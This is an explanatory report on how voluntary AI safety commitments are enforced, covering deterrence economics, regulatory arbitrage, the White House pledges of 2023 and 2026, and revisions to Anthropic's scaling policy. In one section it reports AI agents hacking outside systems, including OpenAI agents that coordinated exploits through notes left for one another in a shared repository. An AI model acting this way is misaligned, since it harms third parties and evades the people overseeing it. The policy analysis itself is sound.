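# Enforcing voluntary AI commitments and preventing developers from moving to lax jurisdictions

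## What voluntary commitments and regulatory arbitrage are

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company makes without being legally required to. Since 2023, AI companies have made many of these promises about how they test models before release, how they protect them from theft and what they disclose. The promises that attract the most attention come from frontier developers, companies whose AI models are among the most capable. Several of these developers also publish a safety framework, which sets out the risks they test for and what they will do if a model reaches a set threshold. Most voluntary commitments carry no stated penalty for breaking them.

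Governments could add penalties. The usual objection is that developers would respond with regulatory arbitrage, arranging where or how they work so that weaker rules apply. OpenAI has warned that arbitrage will drive AI development to places with minimal oversight, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a paper that doubts the argument. Tshilidzi Marwala of the United Nations University raised the same worry from the regulators' side in March 2026, writing in the university's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* that developers who find safety audits too burdensome "might move development" elsewhere, but gave no example of a developer that had.

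### Promises, codes and laws

In 2023 the White House secured voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which scored the companies on their public conduct afterwards, gives some reasons a government might prefer such commitments to a law. Companies can try different ways of meeting them, and the same commitment can work in countries with very different legal systems. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) is much more critical. It rates several AI governance arrangements on six dimensions, and it rates the developers' voluntary commitments as "failing" on four and "strained" on two. The developers write the commitments, define the risks, choose the tests and revise the text on their own. The paper also acknowledges that the developers have built more safety infrastructure than any law required.

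A voluntary code can also have a legal backstop, which is a binding rule that applies to a company if it does not sign the commitment or does not keep it. For example, a developer may refuse to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, but it must still fulfill the duties in the EU's AI Act that the code explains how to meet.

The AI Act is binding law, and a company within its scope cannot opt out. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that compliance can cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models, or add up to 17% to development costs. For a frontier developer, €400,000 would be trivial, but a 17% increase in development costs would not. The most serious breaches carry a turnover fine of up to 7% of a company's worldwide annual revenue.

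Whatever its legal form, a commitment is easier to enforce when its wording makes a breach easy to identify. The economist George Stigler pointed out in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974) that nobody can readily enforce a promise to be "creative, noble, or steadfast in crisis" unless the breach is flagrant. A developer's promise to "prioritise safety" is hard to enforce for the same reason. It is easier to enforce a promise to publish test results before each release, because anyone can check whether the results appeared.

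### What can enforce a promise besides a fine

A company that breaks a promise may still face other consequences. The law professor Elizabeth Pollman describes these consequences through the idea of a social licence, the public's tacit permission for a business to operate. The main case in Pollman's *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* (2019) is the ride-hailing company Uber. In 2017, customers ran a campaign to delete the app, and an Uber engineer published an account of sexual harassment and discrimination at the company. London's transport authority then refused Uber a new licence, partly because the company had used a software tool called Greyball to evade officials investigating it.

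In 2018 a court restored Uber's London licence, for a shorter term than normal, after the company agreed to new local leadership and an independent board. New York City capped the number of ride-share vehicles the same year and set a minimum wage for drivers. In Australia more than a thousand taxi drivers sued Uber. Investors were also putting pressure on companies more generally. Larry Fink, head of the asset manager BlackRock, told chief executives in 2018 that companies without a social purpose would lose their "license to operate from key stakeholders".

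So reputation, customers, staff, investors, courts and new legislation can all partly serve the purpose of a fine. Uber's case overstates their strength, though, because the company had evaded law enforcement, which is much worse than breaking a pledge. Pollman also notes that the public has to see the conduct, and that a company tends to lose more when it harms its own customers than when it harms third parties. Luca Enriques, a professor of corporate law, adds in the Oxford Business Law Blog's *Two Comments on Elizabeth Pollman’s 'Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits'* (2019) that unhappy customers discipline a firm only if they have a competitor to switch to. Enriques expects the social licence to constrain firms ultimately through their fear of a political reaction.

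AI safety promises fit these conditions poorly. A promise to stop a model from helping someone build a weapon mostly protects people who are not customers, and outsiders often cannot see whether the developer kept it. Customers therefore probably put little pressure on developers to keep such a promise. The threat of legislation probably puts more pressure on them, at least while companies believe a legislature might act.

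### When a penalty deters

The standard account of deterrence comes from the economist Gary Becker. In Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the person could get by spending the same time and resources on something else. Let G be the gain from a breach, F the size of the penalty and p the probability that someone imposes it. The expected utility of the breach is then

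p × U(G − F) + (1 − p) × U(G),

where U converts money into utility. If the company values every dollar equally, U drops out and the expression reduces to G − p × F. Keeping the promise yields zero on this scale, so the penalty deters when

p × F > G.

The expected penalty is the probability of conviction, p, times the fine, F. In Stigler's example, a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction carries an expected penalty of $100.

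Suppose a developer has promised eight weeks of outside testing before each release, and skipping the tests would gain it $40 million in earlier sales. The fine for skipping them is $200 million, but the chance of a fine is only 10%, so the expected penalty is $20 million and the developer skips the tests. A regulator could fix this by raising either the chance of a fine to 25% or the fine to $500 million, since either change would bring the expected penalty to $50 million.

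The formula treats those two changes as equal, but they may not be. Becker reports a common view among people with judicial experience that offenders respond more to the probability of punishment than to its severity, and says that none of the prominent theories explain why. Very large penalties also weaken what Stigler calls marginal deterrence: if a thief loses a hand for stealing five dollars, he may as well steal $5,000. A developer that faced the maximum fine for a late report would have no more reason to avoid a far more serious breach.

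Repeated breaches make a fine more likely, but they can still be profitable. The chance of at least one penalty over n breaches is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance of a penalty for each breach. For seven skipped tests at 10% each, that is about 52%. By then, the developer in the example would have gained $280 million, against expected fines of $140 million. Repetition makes skipping tests unprofitable only if the regulator gets better at catching the developer or raises the fine each time.

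A promise with no stated penalty fits the same formula. F is then what the company would lose in customers, staff, investment and political goodwill, and p is the chance that someone notices and reacts.

### When moving pays

Pollman distinguishes jurisdictional regulatory arbitrage, in which a company exploits differences between places, from categorical arbitrage, in which it stays where it is and changes the legal label on what it does. Uber did the latter when it classified its drivers as something other than employees. The worry about AI developers is mainly jurisdictional. Digital businesses have raised similar worries since at least 1996, when the law professor Michael Froomkin wrote about the internet as a source of regulatory arbitrage.

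Relocation means moving a company's legal seat, staff, computers or training runs to another jurisdiction. Market withdrawal means the company stays where it is but does not offer a product in a jurisdiction whose rules it wants to avoid. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, who model AI regulation as a game between governments and companies, cite Google's and Meta's departure from China over its censorship laws as an example of withdrawal.

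The legal scholar Victor Fleischer, whom Pollman quotes, considers arbitrage rational as long as the regulatory savings exceed the added transaction costs. Applied to relocation, with C for the cost of complying, M for the cost of moving and L for the value of the markets, suppliers and staff that the company would lose, moving pays when

C > M + L.

In another example with invented numbers, complying costs a developer $60 million a year. Moving would cost $30 million a year, with the expense spread over several years, plus $220 million a year in lost sales, engineers and supply contracts. The developer stays because complying costs much less than the $250 million a year that moving would cost. A small online business with the same compliance bill would leave if moving cost $5 million and it lost only $10 million.

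*Regulatory Migration to Europe* (2026) describes cryptocurrency token sales as mobile by design, so issuers who feared American enforcement after July 2017 could credibly shift to Europe. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold argue in *AI regulation* that moving is generally expensive for companies that depend on large physical assets and cheap for those that supply something intangible over the internet. A frontier AI developer fits both descriptions, because it sells an intangible service but needs a great many chips and a few hundred people who are hard to replace.

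A company that stays can either comply, at cost C, or break the rule and face an expected penalty of p × F. It will choose whichever costs less, so staying costs a company that is able to comply at most C, however large the fine. This is why the relocation condition does not include the size of the fine. The size does matter, however, if companies can be fined by mistake. Stigler notes that any real enforcement system punishes some innocent parties, and vague duties presumably make this worse. If a developer that keeps all its promises still faces a 1% chance each year of a $2 billion fine (again, invented numbers), staying costs it an expected $20 million more a year. Heavy penalties are therefore more likely to drive companies away when the duties behind them are unclear.

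L is often larger than it looks. Pollman argues that laws come bundled with other laws and with resources such as talent, investors and prestige, so a company can seldom pick out one lenient rule and leave the rest. This is why technology companies cluster in the San Francisco Bay Area despite its high taxes and rents. Amazon invited US cities to bid for its second headquarters, received lucrative offers, and chose the Washington and New York areas, two of the most expensive (it soon dropped New York after local opposition). A single research programme is easier to move than a headquarters, and Amazon did move its drone research to the Canadian border and the United Kingdom when American rules made test flights difficult.

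Companies can also try to change the law instead of escaping it, which Pollman counts as another limit on arbitrage. Uber fought the taxi laws because it wanted to operate everywhere, and a handful of lenient cities would have been of little use to it. A threat to relocate is also weak evidence that relocating would be profitable, because the threat is easy to make and may win the company a softer law.

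Not everyone thinks regulatory arbitrage is bad. Enriques, on the Oxford Business Law Blog, observes that the EU's internal market depends partly on letting firms choose the member state whose laws suit them, and that lawmakers whose rules nobody can escape are monopolists and face the same temptations as other monopolists.

### What can be in different places

A company can have parts in several countries, and each part gives its host country a different kind of leverage over the company, so the phrase "moving abroad" is too imprecise.

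| Part of the business | What the state where it sits can do | How hard it is to move |
|---|---|---|
| Legal seat | Apply its company and tax law | Easy, mostly paperwork |
| Staff | Question, sue or prosecute individuals | Hard, since people have lives and other offers |
| Data centres | Inspect them, seize them or cut the power | Very hard once built, though a developer can rent elsewhere |
| Training run | Apply rules on copying data and building models | Fairly easy if there are chips to rent abroad |
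| Users | Restrict sales, or order local businesses to stop serving the firm | The firm cannot move them, only give them up |

Companies have often split their operations and legal responsibilities between countries. The founders of Kazaa, a music-sharing program, started it in the Netherlands and, after litigation there, sold it to a company incorporated in Vanuatu, which had no copyright law. Google scanned the books for Google Books in the United States, where it could plead fair use, and then offered the service to Europeans. Lancieri and colleagues treat the scanning as a forerunner of AI training because the legally risky step happened in one country and the use in another. In 2018, shortly before the EU's strict new privacy law took effect, Facebook changed its terms, without relocating any staff, to make its American headquarters responsible for the data of 1.5 billion users outside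 Europe instead of its Irish office.

### Rules that attach to users

Facebook did not make that change for its European users. It would have gained little by trying, because the EU's privacy law protects people in the EU wherever the company handling their data is based. Lawyers call this extraterritorial reach, which means that a jurisdiction applies its law to conduct outside its borders, usually because the company sells the product inside them.

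The law professor Anu Bradford explains that such rules are hard to escape because capital can leave when regulation becomes cumbersome, but consumers stay where they are. A company that wants their money has to accept the rules of their market. In the relocation condition, C should include only the costs that a move would remove. If a rule attaches to users, moving the company's seat removes none of the costs of complying with it, so the company would spend M for nothing. It could escape the rule only by withdrawing from the market and losing all its sales there. According to Bradford's *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021), this approach works only for a jurisdiction with a large consumer market, regulators capable of enforcing the rules and the political will to make them strict. If a small country tried it, the company might stop offering the product there.

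Governments have extended their laws in this way after companies got around narrower ones. American and European competition authorities began to prosecute cartels that raised prices at home, wherever the members had met. In 2018 the US Congress required American companies to hand over data stored abroad when served with a warrant, after a court had ruled that Microsoft could withhold emails stored in Europe. Lancieri and colleagues think that firms anticipate such responses, and that this partly explains why moving to evade the law is "relatively rare" even among digital businesses.

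The AI Act also covers a provider anywhere in the world if it places a system on the EU market or its system's output is used in the EU, and requires certain foreign providers to appoint a representative there. A state can also act through an intermediary, which is a business that the firm depends on and a regulator can reach, such as a bank, card network, cloud provider or chip supplier.

Yew and colleagues suggest that a firm could try to avoid the EU AI Act by running its model outside the EU, having people there read the output, and letting only their decisions reach Europeans. The firm could then argue that nobody had used the output in the EU. This is a hypothesis, and they found little documented avoidance of the Act so far. It is also unclear whether EU copyright law covers training abroad, which gives developers some reason to train outside the EU even if they sell there. And a rule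 that depends on sales does little to constrain a developer that trains a dangerous model abroad and never offers it in the jurisdiction, although the model could still do harm there if someone stole or misused it.

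## The White House pledges of 2023 and 2026

The US government has twice accepted safety promises from AI companies when it could have sought legislation, first under Joe Biden in 2023 and then under Donald Trump on 29 September 2026. Neither administration attached a penalty for breaking them. Researchers have had time to check whether companies kept the 2023 promises. The first deadlines under the 2026 promises fall on 31 December.

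### The eight commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, after launching its own AI product. All sixteen made essentially the same eight commitments. The table gives the commitments and the average score that the companies later received from Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

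| Commitment | What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Have staff and outsiders attack the model to find dangerous behaviour, such as help with weapons or hacking | 35% |
| Information sharing | Tell other companies and governments about risks and emerging dangerous abilities | 53% |
| Model weight security | Protect unreleased weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and leaks | 17% |
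| Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders who find and report flaws | 34% |
| Watermarking and provenance | Mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can identify them | 92% |
| Public reporting | Publish each model's abilities, limits, and suitable and unsuitable uses | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | Study bias, privacy and other harms, and empower trust and safety teams | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | Support work on problems such as climate change and cancer, and teach people about AI | 35% |

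The White House pledges of July 2023 filled three pages, and their wording left gaps. They covered only models more powerful overall than the industry's best at the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, so a company that released a slightly weaker model had technically promised nothing about it. In September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own best.

The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. Congress had not passed any by late 2026. Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody withdrew the companies' commitments, so they formally still apply.

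### Scoring the promises

The commitments contain no test for whether a company has kept them. Wang and colleagues therefore divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each a phrase from the original text. Model weight security, for instance, became three indicators: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, whether it runs a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff who need it. The researchers looked for evidence in what each company had itself published by 31 December 2024, and gave the company a point for each indicator that its documents satisfied.

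Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The researchers call this substantial agreement, though two people scoring at random would agree about half the time. They attribute much of the disagreement to the ambiguous wording of the commitments. A regulator or court deciding whether a company had broken its commitments would face the same problem.

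OpenAI scored highest with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. Apple came last with 13%. The average was 53% in the body of the paper and 52% in the published abstract.

Model weight security had the lowest average, at 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on it. (One of the paper's tables gives the average as 23%, because it credits Palantir with all three indicators while the text credits it with none.) OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, with two of the three indicators each. The low score for weight security is probably the most worrying, since someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards.

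A score of zero is weak evidence that a company broke its promise. The researchers gave a zero whenever they found no adequate public documentation, but only the public-reporting commitment required companies to publish anything. A company might guard its weights well and say nothing about it, possibly because a detailed account of its defences could help a thief.

Wang and colleagues counted silence as failure anyway. They argue that the companies made these promises in public and claim to favour transparency, and that scoring only what a company publishes lets it control its own score. They also think most companies could disclose more without harming themselves. At least one company met each of the three weight-security indicators, so companies can evidently publish something about all of them. If the researchers had given silent companies the benefit of the doubt, a company could have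 earned full marks by publishing nothing.

The method is too generous in other places. The 92% for watermarking includes companies that passed automatically because they make no audio or image models; the eight companies that do make them averaged 84%. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers credited any constructive step, even when the company was also doing something that undermined the same goal.

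A yes-or-no score also doesn't measure how well a company did what it promised. A year after the first signatures, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman wrote in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that Google, Microsoft and Meta all paid outsiders for reporting bugs but excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. He thought this arguably still complied, because the commitment was so vague. OpenAI's bug-reporting programme excluded problems with its models altogether. Wang and colleagues later gave OpenAI full marks for third-party reporting, so either the company improved its programme by the end of 2024 or the indicators were easier to satisfy than Stein-Perlman's reading of the promise.

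### Whether the 2023 pledge changed anything

Even a perfect score would not show that the pledge caused a company's conduct. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed two months later, in September 2023. Both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring, so the earlier start probably explains little of the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, against 41% for everyone else, possibly for the same reason.

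The individual indicators also suggest that companies mostly kept the promises that suited them. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which they would do anyway to market them. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams, and no company satisfied the indicator on helping citizens understand AI. Two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, shared non-public information with the government through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. Marketing is a less likely motive for this, so it may be the best candidate for something the pledge encouraged, though the companies might have signed those agreements anyway.

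The 2023 evidence suggests that companies did a good deal of what they had promised and that the leading developers did more than the rest, but outsiders could not check much of this. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise and tailored to each kind of company, and that they require companies to report publicly on what they have done.

### Hacking incidents and an unpublished framework

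Washington had a reason to ask developers for more in 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models online. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that in August two OpenAI researchers traced the incident back to early May. Agents evaluating an unreleased model had struggled to complete their assigned security tasks under normal constraints, and they began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a kind of message board where the agents shared partial exploits and divided up the work.

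That same week, Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another company's systems during a safety test, after a contractor's mistake gave it access to the internet. Anthropic has reported four cases of its Claude models getting into outside systems without authorisation. A class action against OpenAI followed the Hugging Face break-in.

Officials had been working since June on a voluntary framework for testing models before release, and the leading companies agreed to it at the White House in early August. Developers can give the government a model for up to 30 days before launch. According to Nolan, the framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they are state of the art and pose a national security risk. But a person familiar with the briefing said that nobody had clearly defined either "state of the art" or "national security risk".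 Open-weight models, which anyone can download, appear to fall outside the framework, including the Chinese models that worry Washington most.

The developer's own employees would reportedly have limited access to the model during the review. If so, the framework would restrict companies' internal use of unreleased models, which many earlier proposals for AI rules had ignored. The restriction could be expensive for a company that relies on its newest model for its own work.

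The administration does not plan to publish the framework. Only the government could therefore notice a breach, which removes most of the informal penalties for one. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable federal rules, objected that a rulebook does not work if only the companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, whose concern was overregulation, complained that the administration was secretly creating a "de facto licensing regime".

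### The accord of 29 September 2026

The next pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities), was public. Trump and six technology executives signed it at a White House lunch on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. The accord is under 400 words long, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026).

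Mark Zuckerberg of Meta came up with the 2026 pledge. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a state dinner for the Chinese president the week before. According to *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Zuckerberg sat next to the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, at the dinner and then circulated a draft. Jensen Huang of Nvidia helped gather support. Administration officials reportedly contributed to the text, but a company that had to keep the promise wrote most of it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* criticizes voluntary commitments in general for being written by the companies that have to keep them.

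The other signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign. Of the first seven companies to sign in 2023, only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed again. Microsoft and Amazon had both scored well above Nvidia on the 2023 commitments, so staying out is not obviously a sign of worse conduct.

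The companies agreed to four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
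2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The wording is soft. In Mascellino's account, companies training and deploying frontier models "should" establish these measures. Some coverage changed this to "must", including webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). That article also quotes a firmer sentence from the end of the document, in which the signatories declare that their companies "are committed to doing this". Together, the two passages amount to a promise, but what the companies promised is less clear because the accord does not define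 "robust" controls.

The external audit is the most substantial of the four layers, but the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. A developer with undemanding controls would therefore pass if they worked perfectly. The auditors' findings go to the board committee, and none of the four layers provides for publishing them. By the standards that Wang and colleagues recommended, the accord is better targeted than the 2023 commitments, since its security commitments apply only to companies that build models or supply the chips for them, but it gives the public no better way to verify compliance.

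The companies were also already taking several of the steps in some form, or had previously promised to, as *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) points out. Where a company was already taking a step, it can keep that part of the promise without changing what it does.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but the White House announced no mechanism for enforcing it. Asked about misuse, Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with bad actors. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that he did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which pursues companies for deceiving consumers. Trump also said he was considering a board of about ten people to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times'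 *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

### Deadlines without consequences

The accord contained no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some on 3 December after meeting the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance.

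These dates make a breach much easier to spot. On 1 January a journalist can ask Meta whether it has hired an auditor, and the answer is yes or no. The dates do not make the consequences of a breach any worse for the company, though, and by the deterrence formula a higher chance of detection deters little when those consequences are close to zero. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, describes the deadlines as binding but adds that nobody knows what repercussions, if any, a company would face for missing them. Stan reports that the pledges remain voluntary.

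The deadlines also cover only the easy parts. A company can hire an auditor in December and give it very little to do, since the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The companies will write their own timetables for the technical controls and their own minimum standards.

### The case for a pledge, and the reply

The best argument for voluntary pledges is speed. Zuckerberg raised the idea at a dinner, and six companies had signed a text by the following week. Congress was at an impasse, and Johnson said that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the House's own earlier report on AI. A law written in 2024 would probably have included little about agents that break out of a test and hack another company.

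Supporters also value flexibility. Nobody has settled how to audit a frontier model, so letting six companies try it before Congress writes one method into law has some merit. Several people argued to Transformer that the 2023 commitments let policymakers see prototypes of possible policies at work. The signatories of the 2026 accord wrote that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the accord as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but found that it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

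Critics reply that the companies' incentives have not changed. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that "so much faith in self-policing" was wise after the hacking incidents. On the day of the accord, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, OpenAI already had something like the accord's internal team in the employees who raised those warnings, but no one could make the executives heed them. The board committee might do that, if its members are really independent.

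The record so far gives little support to the argument that a pledge is a first draft of a law. The 2023 commitments were also supposed to last only until regulation arrived, but three years later the government accepted another pledge. This does not prove that the first pledge hindered a law, since Congress may have been unable to agree on one. But politicians can use a pledge as a reason to go no further. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, contrasts Amodei, who stressed that the accord was only "a start", with Trump's adviser David Sacks, who treated the matter as more or less settled. Trump promised that day never to "stifle" the technology.

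Some legislators wanted binding rules immediately. On the day of the accord, Senator Mark Warner put forward a bill for mandatory pre-release access, and Senator Ted Cruz objected to it. In the House, Lori Trahan co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would give a civilian agency oversight of frontier AI.

The threat of legislation has probably grown since. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and the Congress elected in November will have a Democratic majority. The companies accepted deadlines a month after the election. They may have been trying to head off a law, but the deadlines may also simply reflect the task force's schedule. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to do its work (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*), so it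 needed some dates before mid-February anyway.

### The Dumfries House Principles

In the same week as the American deadlines, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and others signed a British pledge, the Dumfries House Principles. The ten principles grew out of a meeting King Charles III had called at a Scottish country house two months earlier. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that works on British-American relations, drafted them. The companies agreed to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keep humans in control of them. They also made commitments on fairness, human dignity and the environment.

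LaCasse reports that it is unclear how binding the principles are. Even if they are binding, they would be harder to enforce than the American accord, because a promise of prudence is as vague as a promise to "prioritise safety". Their vagueness may be part of their appeal to signatories. Microsoft, which did not join the accord in September, signed the principles.

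## Developers' own safety frameworks and how they were revised

The White House pledges did not specify how dangerous a model would have to be before its developer should hold it back. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen AI companies agreed to set those limits themselves in the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each would publish a safety framework with thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, notes that the signatories included companies from China and the United Arab Emirates. More companies had joined by February 2025, when the frameworks were due.

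There was already some reason to doubt that developers would keep their commitments. At the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, four developers had agreed to let government testers examine their models before release. By late April 2024, three had yet to provide access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Giving testers access also demands less of a developer than stopping work on a model while competitors continue.

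### How a framework works

Most frameworks follow the same four steps. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which predates the Seoul summit, is a good example because the company has published every version.

1. **Threshold.** The developer describes an ability that would make a model dangerous. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe.
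2. **Test.** The developer checks whether the model is near the threshold. From October 2024 Anthropic did this comprehensively after a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) or six months of other improvements.
3. **Required safeguard.** If the model reaches the threshold, the developer has to protect it better. For the weapons threshold, Anthropic uses filters that block dangerous requests, tighter access controls, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and stronger security around the weights.
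4. **Decision.** Someone decides whether to go ahead. At Anthropic this is the chief executive, together with a member of staff called the Responsible Scaling Officer.

Because the company controls every step, it can raise the threshold, choose an easier test or require a weaker safeguard, and so continue without openly breaking its promise.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, has a similar structure. It rates dangerous abilities on a scale whose top two levels are "High" and "Critical". Under the first version, OpenAI would stop developing a model that it still rated Critical after adding safeguards.

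### Anthropic's promise to stop

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The promise remained in the policy through three revisions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

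The table lists the main changes in each version, based on the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and the policy texts. Version 3.4 was still current in early December 2026.

| Version | What Anthropic loosened | What Anthropic tightened |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 15 October 2024 | Tests every six months instead of three; no tests fixed in advance | New threshold for models that can greatly speed up AI research |
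| 2.1, 31 March 2025 | No duty to design the tests for the next safety level ahead of time | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
| 2.2, 14 May 2025 | Security standard no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Nothing |
| 3.0, 24 February 2026 | No promise to stop regardless of what rivals do | Regular risk reports, public safety goals, outside review in some cases |
| 3.1, 2 April 2026 | Nothing | Nothing binding, but a clearer statement that Anthropic may pause whenever it sees fit |
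| 3.2, 29 April 2026 | Nothing | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors, can request outside review and approves the reviewers |
| 3.3, 26 May 2026 | Novel-weapons threshold now requires a model that can replace scarce experts | The same threshold now covers harm on the scale of COVID-19, not only far beyond it |
| 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Stricter test for when AI has sped up AI research; fewer staff see the full risk report | Anthropic must disclose when it has redacted a public report |

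Anthropic said in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that it faced a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

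Anthropic's July 2026 change to the AI-research threshold could matter a great deal. The company's promises about rivals apply only to models past this threshold, so a narrower definition postpones them. Suppose that AI progress would have slowed to half its old speed without help from AI, but AI tools have kept it at the old speed. The tools have doubled the pace compared with a world without them, but Anthropic would not count this as a dramatic acceleration, because overall progress has not sped up. Its reason is that the threshold is supposed to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace may simply continue. A model that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost would still cross the threshold.

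### Clauses that depend on rivals

Anthropic retained a promise to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of everyone else, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at the frontier can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. It has also promised "a significant effort" to match any rival's better safeguard that it could adopt at similar cost, though not necessarily to delay in order to do so.

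These clauses don't cover the most likely case. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals have all passed the threshold, but only one rival is careful. Anthropic is not clearly ahead, and not all its competitors are safe, so neither of its promises to delay applies.

In the deterrence formula, a competitor's progress raises G, the gain from breaking a promise to stop. Anthropic's two promises cover the situations where G is lowest, because either nobody is close enough to overtake it or everyone at the frontier is bearing similar burdens. This makes the promises more believable than the old one, but they do not apply when Anthropic would lose a lot by stopping. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

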